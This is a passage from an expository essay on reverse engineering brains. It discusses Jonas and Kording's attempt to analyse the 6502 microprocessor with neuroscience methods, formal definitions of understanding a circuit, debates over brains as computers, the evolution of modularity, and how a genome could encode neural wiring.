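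Next they damaged the transistors one at a time. Although they write of removing transistors, they actually forced each one permanently on, which is closer to making a neuron fire without pause than to killing it. The choice matters. If one of the two switches in a NAND gate is stuck on, the gate still responds to its other input, but if the switch is stuck off, the output never changes. A game passed the test if the damaged chip got far enough to draw the first frame. Jonas and Kording report these results:

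| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share of all 3,510 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

The four counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be too high by one. Either way, about 385 transistors, or 11 per cent, mattered for some games but not others.

The 186 transistors that stopped a single game carry out simple functions such as adding, according to Jonas and Kording. A game's rules are in the program on its cartridge, and no part of the processor is reserved for them. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2017), a blog post critical of the study, quotes a podcast in which Jonas jokes that a neuroscientist would announce the discovery of "the Donkey Kong transistors" and credit them with Mario's urge to fight the ape.

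A hypothetical fault shows how an adding circuit could be mistaken for a *Donkey Kong* circuit. Suppose that damage to one transistor blocks the carry out of the fourth column of an eight-bit adder. The chip still gets 14 for 9 + 5, because that column produces no carry, but it gets 1 instead of 17 for 9 + 8. If *Donkey Kong* is the only game that needs such a carry before its first frame, and it cannot start with a wrong sum, the fault will stop only *Donkey Kong*. A programmer could then make the same transistor essential to *Space Invaders* by changing one number in that game's code. The lesion result depends on both the chip and the program, so nobody can infer the transistor's role from it without knowing what the program was doing.

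The result for the 1,565 transistors whose removal had "no effect" needs similarly careful interpretation. Some of them may matter only after the first frame, or only to programs outside the experiment.

### Recording from transistors

For the recording methods, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on. They then plotted tuning curves, which in neuroscience show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of what the animal sees or does. They used the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn in *Space Invaders* as the feature. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some switched most often at one brightness, and others had more complicated curves.

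Jonas and Kording show tuning curves for five transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If a program does one job while the screen is mostly dark and another while it is bright, every transistor that is busy during the second job will appear to respond to brightness. The curve accurately describes this correlation, but it is misleading when taken as a description of what the transistor does.

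They also recorded which of 64 transistors switched on in the same short interval. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that each transistor was acting independently. But assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how many would switch on at once. Neuroscientists had found the same combination in real neurons, and many took it as a clue to how neurons interact.

A one-bit adder shows how pairs of signals can look unrelated in a tightly connected circuit. If its three inputs vary at random, its sum bit is not correlated with any one of them, although together they determine it completely. The chip's transistors interact very simply, through wires and switches, but they produce much the same statistics as a brain, so we cannot tell from the statistics which kind of interaction produced them.

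Brain researchers often have to record the summed activity of many neighbouring cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching within five regions of the chip and smoothing the result. Each region had its own rhythms, and the power of the signal fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some researchers regard that pattern as a sign of "self-organized criticality", in which a system keeps itself close to a tipping point, but it is hard to see how that could apply to a processor. The chip has periodic activity, including a real clock, but the particular frequencies in each region are side effects of the computation. The result also undermines the common inference in neuroscience that a rich mixture of frequencies reflects a variety of biological components, because the chip has only one kind of transistor.

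The same regional signals served for a test of Granger causality, a statistical method that neuroscientists use to infer which brain regions influence which. It compares two ways of predicting a signal *y*. One uses only the past of *y*, and the other adds the past of a second signal *x*:

*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t* − 1) + … + *a*ₖ*y*(*t* − *k*) + error

*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t* − 1) + … + *a*ₖ*y*(*t* − *k*) + *b*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *b*ₖ*x*(*t* − *k*) + error

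If the second prediction is reliably better, *x* is said to "Granger-cause" *y*. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions. This method did better than most. It correctly indicated that the circuits that decode instructions affect the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where the chip keeps results of arithmetic. But during *Donkey Kong* it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

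Jonas and Kording do not trace the cause of each error, but the false link looks like the familiar problem of a common cause. When two circuits respond to the same instruction at slightly different times, activity in one can predict activity in the other even if neither affects the other. Statisticians can correct for the common cause only if they have recorded it. The missing link may have gone undetected because *Pitfall* seldom used that route while starting up, or because the effect was nonlinear and the equations detect only linear effects.

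Finally, they analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once using dimensionality reduction, a family of methods for describing many signals as mixtures of a few. They chose non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of data *X* by a product *WH* in which no entry of *W* or *H* is negative. With 3,510 transistors and 100,000 time steps, *X* has 351 million entries, while *W* and *H* together have only about 621,000 with six components. Each column of *W* shows how strongly each transistor takes part in one component, and the matching row of *H* shows how active that component is over time.

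Jonas and Kording compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the processor's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The method had found real features of the chip, but they explain very little about how it computes. This kind of method looks for whatever accounts for the most variation in the data, and signals that drive a great many transistors account for much of it. A bit that determines which instruction comes next may matter far more but account for very little of the variation. Jonas and Kording also had the help of a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain, and they chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

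### What the failure shows

Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods may not produce a meaningful understanding of neural systems "regardless of the amount of data". Their experiments support the narrower claim that standard methods, applied one by one to a chip starting three games, did not lead to a textbook account of the chip. The data were complete and free of noise, so more of the same data would not have helped.

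The study did not show that the necessary information was missing. Hardware analysts can recover adders and registers from netlists, as Klix and colleagues did with Apple's chip, because they know what an adder looks like. Nor did anyone test whether neuroscientists could work out the microprocessor if they were free to plan each experiment based on the last. Jonas and Kording blame current approaches, not neuroscientists. They also judged the results by eye against what they already knew, without a score that others could use to compare methods.

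*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a recent paper on the structure of AI systems, gives a popular reading of the study, that the analyses fell short because they lacked a theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording similarly remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them. The success of hardware analysts makes this explanation plausible, but the 6502 study alone cannot establish it, because nobody repeated the analyses with such a theory to see whether they worked better.

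Neuroscientists were divided over the study. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* describes a workshop at MIT where some of the audience told Jonas they had thought of the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory sided with the study and thought the lesion experiment captured a central problem, that neuroscientists can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

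### Is a processor a fair substitute for a brain?

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". A processor can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", and learning changes the wiring.

The blog SelfAwarePatterns develops this objection by arguing that processors run roughly a million times faster than nervous systems, so engineers can put most functions in software. An engineer with much slower parts would have to build those functions into the hardware, and the same constraint should apply to a brain. That would explain why damage to a particular brain region often causes a particular loss. One of the blog's readers added that if a processor were simulating a neural network one neuron at a time, breaking a transistor could affect every simulated neuron. The nearest biological equivalent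 would be disabling a gene in all the cells.

According to the blog, Jonas answered that nobody can be sure the brain has no large software layer. That is true but weak, since the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes such a layer. The paper gives a better reply, that brain circuits can also change how they respond to their inputs, so even a brain region with fixed wiring may not have a fixed function. Still, the objection considerably weakens the lesion result. *Donkey Kong* was never in the chip, so a search for its transistors was bound to mislead. The objection weakens the Granger analysis much less, because that analysis was meant to find which hardware modules influence which. The answer was in the hardware, and the method still got part of it wrong.

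The same blog post argues against using games as probes. It compares asking which transistors *Donkey Kong* needs to damaging a person's brain to see which parts are needed for playing *Donkey Kong*, and argues that it makes more sense to test basic abilities. For the 6502, these would be adding, comparing, and loading and storing numbers. Jonas and Kording accept most of this. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and they list control over the running code among the improvements they would most like to see. They defend their approach by arguing that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement together.

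The defence is only partly convincing. A researcher can't reduce an animal's behaviour to one operation, but can compare two tasks that differ in one respect. A reader made this point to Jonas and Kording (2017) in a public question session for *PLOS Science Wednesday*, noting that a lesion in a monkey might impair reaching but leave grasping intact. On the chip, a researcher could compare a loop of additions with a loop of logical ANDs. A fault that spoiled only the additions would point towards the carry circuits and wouldn't suggest a part specific to one game. So the choice of games made the chip look harder to understand than it had to be. But even a successful comparison would just locate a function, which Jonas and Kording regard as only a first step.

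The Stanford neuroscientist Tyler Benster thinks Jonas and Kording also underrate how experimenters work in practice. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, he describes a study in which Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron in the brains of larval zebrafish during a specific task. They used the recordings to choose small groups of cells, destroyed some groups with a laser, and stimulated others to see which neurons responded. Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation or used one method's results to plan the next experiment.

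Benster argues that this approach could work on a chip. An experimenter would control the voltages on one transistor and learn that it is a switch, then test a handful of transistors together and discover logic gates, then move up to adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these findings might explain the chip well enough to satisfy an engineer. The plan is credible for a chip because a gate has only a few inputs and each module can be put into a chosen state and retested. Benster admits that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy of modules, so the plan's weak point is deciding what to test after the single neuron.

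Benster also contrasts the subtle effects of lesions in fish with the "crash-or-run" behaviour of computers. Some of that contrast arises because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared, so they would have counted a fault that displayed the wrong colours as harmless.

Sejnowski's remaining objections are that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and that they respond differently to the same situation on different occasions. Jonas and Kording reply that most such differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is small and deterministic, and its parts can be damaged one at a time without healing. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to trust it on a brain.

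This is a good reply about noise and size, but it is weaker as a general rule because a brain may also have helpful features that a processor lacks. Jonas and Kording concede that large mammalian brains are much more specialized by region than the 6502, which could make regional recordings and tuning curves more informative there, though they add that this modularity may be partly an illusion, since neurons within one area often respond in very different ways. Researchers therefore have to judge how well each method carries over from chip to brain separately, by checking which of its assumptions hold in each system.

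Some critics reject the comparison. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) suggests that the large brain projects may be wrong to assume that the brain is a computer, and cites the psychologist Robert Epstein, who denies that brains process information or store memories. If Epstein is right, a description in terms of registers and adders is the wrong model for what neuroscientists should seek. But a statistical method for finding influences between signals does not assume that the signals come from a computer, so its mistakes on the chip would still be mistakes.

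Jonas and Kording have asked for fairly modest changes. Kording said in the question session that tuning curves and Granger causality are "great", but that thousands of laboratories should not scale them up before anyone understands what the results mean. He was harsher about the term "functional connectivity". He said that statisticians in the field know their connections are only statistical regularities, but that every experimentalist he had discussed it with wanted to read them as causes.

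### What would count as understanding the chip?

Jonas and Kording said their results fell short of a "satisfying understanding", which leaves open how anyone would recognize such an understanding. They considered several standards, including Lazebnik's repair test and the ability to describe a brain region's inputs, outputs and operations so precisely that an artificial part could replace it. They also discussed Marr's three levels.

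Repairing a system does not require understanding it, since a technician can fix a radio by swapping parts until it plays. Nor does replacing a circuit, since an exact copy could replace the original without anyone understanding how either works, as the Visual6502 team's simulation shows. Marr's levels specify what kinds of explanation to look for, but they do not provide a test that someone could fail.

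Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to define the repair test mathematically. They require an investigator to produce a short description of the system that is enough to change its behaviour in a desired way with as few interventions as possible. The limit on length rules out storing a complete simulation or a list of every possible experiment, and the limit on interventions rules out replacing the whole system.

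Their formal version has these parts:

- The system *C* is a network of nodes. At each time step, every node calculates a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes that feed into it, and at most one symbol of outside input. Some nodes are outputs.
- The input-output relationship *f* gives the system's output for every input.
- One intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. After a set *Z* of interventions, the system has a new relationship, *f*_Z.
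- The goals form a collection *H* of sets *F*ₚ. Each *F*ₚ contains all the relationships that would be acceptable for goal *p*.
- The investigator sees the complete network and every node's function, and must then write a computer program no more than *M* bits long. Given any goal *p*, the program may try out up to *Q* sets of interventions, learning each time only whether the result meets a stated goal.

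The investigator has reverse engineered *C*, relative to *H*, *L*, *M* and *Q*, if for every goal *p* the program returns a set *Z* such that

*f*_Z is in *F*ₚ, and |*Z*| = min{|*Z*′| : *f*_Z′ is in *F*ₚ} ≤ *L*.

Here |*Z*| is the number of interventions in the set. If no set of *L* or fewer interventions would work, the program has to report that there is no solution.

One of Gurushankar and Grover's examples is a small communication network that has to deliver two bits, *a* and *b*, to each of two receivers. The first receiver gets *a* on its own wire, and the second gets *b* on another. Both also get a shared bit, *m*, which is 1 when *a* and *b* differ and 0 when they match. Each receiver can compute its missing bit from the two it gets. For example, if the first receiver gets *a* = 1 and *m* = 1, then *b* must be 0.

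Suppose the goals are to disturb only the first receiver, only the second, or both. Flipping the bit on the first receiver's own wire disturbs only the first, flipping the bit on the second receiver's own wire disturbs only the second, and flipping *m* disturbs both. A three-line program can list these answers. It meets the definition with *L* = 1 and *Q* = 0, since each goal takes one intervention and no trials.

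Another example shows the value of a short description. A message travels along the diagonal of a square grid of nodes, and the goal is to make it come out at some other node. Extending the path straight from the diagonal to that node takes the fewest interventions, so reaching column 5, row 2 takes three. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, a table of answers would need a million entries, while the rule "go straight to the diagonal" needs only a few instructions and enough memory for two coordinates.

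The definition can also distinguish systems that behave identically. Circuits A and B in the table of invented neurons at the start both produce 60 spikes a second from an input of 10. Suppose a doctor wants to silence the output and can reach only the middle neuron. In circuit A, the doctor must silence that neuron, but in circuit B, where it inhibits the output, the doctor must make it fire four times as fast. The doctor could not choose between these opposite treatments using a model that only reproduced the output.

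Gurushankar and Grover had treatment in mind. Surgeons already implant electrodes in the brain's reward network, a group of regions involved in desire and motivation, to treat severe depression and addiction, and each additional implant means more surgery. Researchers know a good deal about which of these regions respond to pleasant or unpleasant events, but not what function each one computes. A simplified example shows how that function can affect the number of interventions needed. Suppose one group of cells, the hotspot, increases two outputs, and another, the coldspot, reduces them. The hotspot's signal is 10, and the goal is to set both outputs to 6. If each output is the hotspot's signal minus the coldspot's, one intervention that sets the coldspot to 4 is enough. If the second output is instead the hotspot's signal divided by the coldspot's, it needs a coldspot signal of about 1.67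 while the first still needs 4, so the surgeon has to intervene in two places. A diagram with arrows for "increases" and "reduces" would look the same in both cases.

Gurushankar and Grover also proved that no algorithm can reverse engineer every system of this kind if the nodes can hold infinitely many different values. Such networks can imitate any computer program. A general method would have to recognize when a system already meets the goal and needs no interventions, and a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice implies that no algorithm can always decide this correctly. The proof does not rule out reverse engineering a particular brain or chip. If the nodes can hold only finitely many values, the problem is decidable, although it may take far too long to solve in practice.

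The definition is much harder to satisfy for some goals than for others. If a permanent fault counts as one intervention, Jonas and Kording's lesion results already satisfy it for the goal of stopping *Donkey Kong* without affecting the other games. The answer is the number of a single transistor, which takes 12 bits to write down, but nobody would call that an understanding of the 6502. Making every sum come out one too high is a better test of understanding. In a row of one-bit adders, this can be done with one intervention, by feeding a constant 1 into the carry input of the rightmost column. Someone who knew how the adder works would see this at once, but the lesion table would not lead anyone to it.

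## Does a brain have a design, and where would it be written?

Engineers designed the 6502, so an analyst can expect a reason for where each wire runs. Nobody designed the brain, and Guest and colleagues conclude that neither of their two kinds of reverse engineering fits it. Other researchers think reverse engineering can work without a designer, because natural selection also produces parts that are there for a reason. The word "design" can mean those reasons or a plan that existed before the thing itself, and it matters which one a neuroscientist needs.

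### Reading an organ as the answer to a problem

In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) defines reverse engineering as interpreting an existing artifact by working out the considerations that must have governed its design. In his example, Raytheon wants to compete with an electronic device made by General Electric. Raytheon's engineers buy several of the devices, run them, x-ray them and take them apart. They assume that General Electric had a reason for every piece, so they ask why certain wires are so heavy and what the extra registers are for.

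Dennett holds that biologists do the same with organisms, and even that biology simply is the reverse engineering of natural systems. William Harvey's seventeenth-century work on the blood fits this description well. The valves in the veins let blood through only towards the heart, which makes little sense if the veins carry blood out to the body, as most doctors then believed. Harvey inferred that blood returns to the heart through the veins, and his inference works no matter who or what put the valves there.

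In *Dennett*, a student's commentary that quotes much of the paper, Hunt (2001) asks why chemistry would not count as reverse engineering too. The reason seems to be that a chemist can explain why water boils at a certain temperature but has no reason to ask what the boiling is for. A biologist can ask what a body part is for, and natural selection provides an answer. If animals with valves left more offspring because the valves stopped blood from flowing backwards, then preventing that backflow helps explain why animals have valves today.

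Some features have no such explanation. In a giraffe, one of the nerves to the voice box runs down the neck into the chest, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. The same route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and it lengthened as necks did. Dennett replies that reverse engineers already allow for historical accidents and clumsy repairs, and that biologists can do the same. That is fair, but an anatomist who had only the giraffe to study could spend a long time looking for the advantage of the detour.

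Dennett also argues that the method should work best on tightly constrained problems, because an investigator who knows the problem can guess much of the solution. If five teams each design a wooden bridge for the same gorge and the same load, they will probably arrive at similar bridges, because there are only so many efficient ways to use wood. Marr's cash register was a loosely constrained problem, since several different calculations met the shoppers' requirements. Biologists disagree about how tightly animals are constrained. Big Think's *Richard Dawkins on reverse engineering evolution’s optimal beauty* contrasts Dawkins's view with that of colleagues who believe that selection produces animals that are merely good enough. An engineer's guess about an organ is more likely to be right if selection does better than that, as Dawkins thinks it does.

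### Brette's case against the engineering view

In *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette argues against reverse engineering as an approach to the brain. He defines engineering as using knowledge to solve technical problems and to build an artifact with a plan. Evolution involves no knowledge and no plan. It is the natural selection of random structural changes, which are seldom the changes an engineer would choose. Brette notes that a mutation does not add a synapse between two chosen neurons, but might make the whole brain grow larger or fold differently. He concludes that calling the brain a computer programmed by evolution amounts to describing intelligent design, not Darwinism.

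Could the brain be a computer that something else programs? Brette takes "programmable" to mean that someone can change certain elements of a system arbitrarily in order to reach a goal. The usual candidates for these elements are the strengths of the synapses, which modellers call weights. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that a network of very simple model neurons can compute any logical function. A neuron of this kind has inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and fires when

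*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ ≥ *θ*.

With both weights at 1 and the threshold *θ* at 2, the model neuron fires only if both inputs are on, so it computes AND. If the modeller lowers the threshold to 1, it computes OR. The weights and threshold are parameters, which the modeller sets before running the model, while the inputs and output are variables, which change as it runs.

Brette objects that this line exists only in the model. In a brain, the weights change as well, and they change according to processes in the tissue. A common textbook rule for learning is

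*w*(*t* + 1) = *w*(*t*) + *ηx*(*t*)*y*(*t*),

where *x* and *y* are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons and *η* is a small constant. Under this rule the weight grows whenever both neurons are active together. It has become one more variable, and no user is free to give it whatever value a new task would need. A cat cannot program itself to play chess. Someone with the power to rewire the cat's brain at will might get it to play, but the same person could wire a heap of loose transistors into a chess computer, and nobody thinks the heap is already a computer.

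This is a strong argument against treating the brain as a general-purpose machine that runs replaceable software, and it is consistent with Sejnowski's complaint about the 6502. It is a much weaker argument against reverse engineering. A one-bit adder is not programmable either, and has no user or instructions, but an analyst can still recover its function.

In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) makes a separate argument about whether brains compute. An algorithm is a finite set of elementary operations carried out in some order. Astronomers can use one to predict where a planet will be, but the planet does not carry it out. A computer can likewise solve the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes, by advancing in small time steps that the membrane itself does not take. Brette therefore thinks that people who say the brain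 computes the position of a sound should explain what the operations are, or what in the brain represents the position. Engineers can give that explanation for a processor. It is reasonable to ask neuroscientists for one too, and it may be possible for some circuits but not others.

Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap had argued a few months earlier that most of this dispute is about words. They define a computer, in a passage Brette quotes, as physical machinery that "can in theory compute any computable function". A brain qualifies because a person with enough paper and patience can follow any program. Many people who deny that brains are computers are thinking of something more like a laptop, which works through a stored program step by step, and Richards and Lillicrap agree that a brain is nothing like that.

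Brette answered that "can in theory" leaves out the requirement that matters, which is that a user can give the machine instructions. Without that requirement, he argued, the heap of transistors would qualify. He conceded that an educated person who follows the rules of multiplication is, in a trivial sense, a computer. Brette's book, however, denies that a person can literally be one. The concession seems right, but it settles little, because a person who can follow written rules need not use them to see or walk.

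Richards and Lillicrap are right that the label decides nothing by itself, but some of the assumptions that come with it affect experiments. A researcher who expects fixed hardware will treat a wiring diagram as permanent, while one who expects learning to change the hardware will ask how old the diagram is. The argument continues in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a December debate between two neuroscientists and a philosopher, partly about whether to use the word "computation" for brain activity at all.

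Brette and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. Brette denies that there was ever a plan, and Dennett's method does not need one. It needs parts that persist because of what they do, and a blind process can produce those. But engineers also arrange parts so that other people can understand them one at a time, and Dennett's argument does not show that evolution does this. Dennett himself worried that it might not. Human designers fear unforeseen side effects, so they insulate subsystems from one another and give each a single job. Evolution has no foresight, so unforeseen side effects do not hinder it. Most of them do harm, but a few are useful and survive, so one part can end up with several functions.

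### Do evolved systems come apart?

The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon was more hopeful. He thought that evolved complex systems would usually be "nearly decomposable". *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2012) gives his two conditions for this: over short periods, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods, it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

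Simon illustrated this with heat in a building. Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The cubicles start at 10 and 30 degrees in the first room and at 20 and 40 in the second. Within minutes, the first room evens out to 20 degrees and the second to 30. Over the following hours, heat leaks through the thick wall until both rooms reach 25. Predicting the slow change in the second room requires only the average temperature of the first, not how the heat was originally divided between its cubicles. If brains are like this, neuroscientists can study one part at a time and then put the results together.

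Simon explains why he expects such systems with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds one part after another, and his unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys at most one unfinished unit. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and Hora needs about 1,170. By analogy, evolution should produce complex organisms much sooner if they consist of stable parts. The analogy is loose, because every ancestor of an animal was itself a working animal, not a half-finished one.

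Schierwagen thinks neuroscientists have taken near-decomposability for granted. He spells out what he calls their fundamental assumption as a formula:

*P*(*S*) = *P*₁(*S*₁) ∧ *P*₂(*S*₂) ∧ … ∧ *P*ₘ(*S*ₘ).

Here *P* is an ability of the whole system *S*, such as recognizing a face. The formula breaks the ability into smaller ones, *P*₁ to *P*ₘ, and assigns each to a physical part, *S*₁ to *S*ₘ. The sign ∧ means "and". Schierwagen objects that one function may be spread over many parts and that one part may serve many functions. He cites the ecologist Richard Levins, who wrote around 1970 that when subsystems have evolved together, it may not even be clear what the subsystems are. Schierwagen says that taking a system apart does not work if its parts interact strongly and nonlinearly. He concludes that cognitive science must give up the assumption that it can understand and copy minds by reverse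 engineering.

The warning about functions and parts is sound, but the conclusion is too sweeping. By Schierwagen's own account, decomposability comes in degrees, so researchers have to find out how decomposable a given brain is. He also links decomposability too closely to linearity. Logic gates are highly nonlinear, and the columns of an adder depend heavily on one another, yet an analyst can understand an adder column by column because each column affects the next only through a single carry wire. A module needs a narrow and known connection to its surroundings, but its internal workings can be highly nonlinear.

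An experiment from the 1990s shows how badly that condition can fail in an evolved system. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an FPGA, the kind of reconfigurable chip that Klix and colleagues later found in the iPhone. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. The circuit could use a block of 100 cells but no clock. This is awkward for a designer, because each cell switches within billionths of a second and has nothing to time a much slower tone with.

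Thompson began with 50 random configurations. He loaded each onto the real chip, played it both tones, and scored it by how much its average output differed between them. The better configurations supplied the next generation, with some mixing and random changes. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly.

To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson held each cell's output constant in turn and watched for changes. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no path to the circuit's output, even through other cells. One didn't send its result anywhere, yet holding that result constant still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the configuration to another area of the same chip, it worked less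 well.

A complete netlist of Thompson's circuit would therefore have left out some of the connections that made it work. The 6502's designers made sure its transistors mattered only as switches, but Thompson's selection procedure had no such rule and kept anything that raised the score. A list of a brain's synapses also omits some influences, such as neuromodulators. Still, the problem is probably less severe for neuroscience than Thompson's circuit suggests. Thompson scored every configuration on the same piece of silicon, so its quirks could help. Animals have to grow new brains in every generation from slightly different materials, so a trick that works in only one animal will not last.

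Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon asked in 2005 what might make evolution produce modules. They simulated the evolution of small circuits of NAND gates with four inputs. One goal was

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*),

where XOR is 1 when its two inputs differ. When this goal stayed the same throughout, the simulations usually produced tangled circuits that worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and the same formula with OR in place of AND. Now the circuits tended to develop one module that compared *a* with *b*, another that compared *c* with *d*, and a third that combined the results. With inputs 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, the comparisons give 1 and 0, so the answer is 0 under the AND goal and 1 under the OR goal. A modular circuit can adapt to the switch by changing only its last stage, while a tangled one may need changes all over.

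Modularity depended on the goals having sub-problems in common, and it faded when the goal stopped changing. Shared sub-problems may also favor modularity in animals, which need to judge distance whether they are hunting, fleeing or jumping. That is only a guess, since the simulated circuits were tiny and the experimenters had chosen goals that split neatly into parts. But the simulations do show that selection can produce both modular and non-modular circuits, so we cannot tell whether brains are modular just from the fact that they evolved.

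The wiring alone does not reveal a brain's design. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) describes how densely connected clusters of neurons can arise from the timing of growth. If neurons form synapses only during certain periods, the number of periods sets the number of clusters, their length sets the clusters' size, and their overlap sets how strongly the clusters connect to one another. A cluster might therefore show which cells matured together but not which cells share a function. Efe and colleagues found a similar problem in chips.

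### A program that one cell could run

Even without a blueprint, a brain must get its structure from somewhere. In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Anthony Zador, who defended the microprocessor study, and his colleague Stan Kerstjens treat this as an engineering problem. They imagine giving a computer scientist the complete wiring diagram of a brain and asking for a program that a single cell could run to grow into that brain. The program has to fit into a genome, which they put at about 1 gigabyte, and finish within about a year. The same approach has to work for a worm with 302 neurons, a fly with 10⁵, a mouse with 10⁸ and a human with 10¹⁰.

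One way to store the diagram is as a list, which is easy for the worm. A table with a row and a column for each of its 302 neurons, and a 1 wherever two of them connect, has 302 × 302 = 91,204 entries, or about 11 kilobytes at one bit each.

For a larger brain, it is cheaper to list only the connections that exist. Giving each of *N* neurons its own number takes log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. If every neuron has *s* synapses, the whole list needs *N* × *s* × log₂ *N* bits. A mouse has 10⁸ neurons, so each number takes 27 bits. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, which is a cautious assumption, the mouse has 10¹¹ synapses, and the list needs

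10¹¹ × 27 = 2.7 × 10¹² bits,

or about 340 gigabytes. The genome is more than 300 times too small.

| Animal | Neurons | Bits to number a neuron | List at 1,000 synapses per neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly | 10⁵ | 17 | 0.2 GB |
| Mouse | 10⁸ | 27 | 340 GB |
| Human | 10¹⁰ | 34 | 42,500 GB |

Even a more economical list of connections would not fit in the genome. If a mouse neuron could connect only to the 10,000 cells nearest to it, 14 bits would be enough to name a partner, but the list would still take 175 gigabytes. These figures leave out the strength of each synapse. *evolution could encode the brain in dna*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows four bits for the strength of each human synapse and four for the choice among nearby cells. With 10¹⁴ synapses, this comes to 10¹⁴ bytes, about 100,000 times the size of the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025)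 allows 64 bits for each connection in a human brain and finds a total about a million times the genome's size.

The mismatch in size shows that a mouse's wiring must follow from much shorter rules or depend heavily on chance and experience, and probably does both. A short program can print a million digits of π, because the digits follow from a rule, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses can hardly be shorter than the results themselves. The mismatch alone therefore does not prove that the genome leaves the wiring open. This conclusion holds whether or not one accepts Brette's view that the genome only specifies proteins and constrains development, because a gigabyte of genome cannot single out one diagram from all those that a 340-gigabyte list could describe.

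Kerstjens and Zador examine three strategies, based on identity, guideposts and coordinates. Under an identity strategy, each neuron carries a unique label, and its axon searches for cells with particular other labels. This requires storing which neurons connect to which, so it runs into the storage problem. The search would also take too long. Even if an axon wandering without directions could check one cell every second, which is far faster than real axons grow, it would need up to three years to check all the neurons of a mouse and 317 years for a human. Neither problem matters much in a worm, because its nervous system is so small.

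Axons can follow guideposts. In insect embryos, some of the earliest axons grow from one landmark cell to the next. Following directions takes less work than searching, but the directions have to be stored. A route with ten landmarks and eight possible directions at each would take 30 bits. A separate route for every mouse neuron would take 375 megabytes, more than a third of the genome, and would bring each axon to only one place. For human neurons, the routes would take 37.5 gigabytes. If thousands of neurons share a route, the storage needed per neuron falls to almost nothing, but thousands of axons then arrive together and some other mechanism has to sort them.

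If each cell has coordinates that reflect its position, the program can use a rule instead of a list of connections. The rule relates positions in one area to positions in another. For example, a cell at position (*u*, *v*) in the eye might send its axon to position (*u*, *v*) in a visual area of the brain. The same rule works for a thousand cells or a hundred million. Real axons from the eye do something like this, using molecules whose concentration changes gradually across both the eye and the target.

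Coordinates also remove the need for a blind search, because an axon can keep moving in whichever direction brings it closer to its target value. If a mouse's neurons formed a cube, each side would be about 464 cells long, so an axon that moved only along the three axes would pass at most about 1,400 cells instead of 100 million. In a human-sized cube, the longest such route would pass about 6,500.

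Each cell still has to obtain its coordinates. The traditional explanation is signalling chemicals that spread through the tissue. SciTechDaily, a science news site, describes another possibility that Kerstjens and colleagues proposed in the journal *Neuron* in March 2026. A cell may get its rough position from its ancestry, because related cells stay close together. A simplified version shows why this would scale well. If one cell and all its descendants keep dividing in two, 27 rounds produce 134 million cells. A cell that recorded which of the two daughters it was at each division would have a 27-bit address, and cells with similar addresses would be close relatives, so they would be near each other. A brain a hundred times larger would need only seven more rounds. This is a model of how cells could find their positions, and experiments will have to establish how far they actually do it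 this way.

### What a growth program would and would not explain

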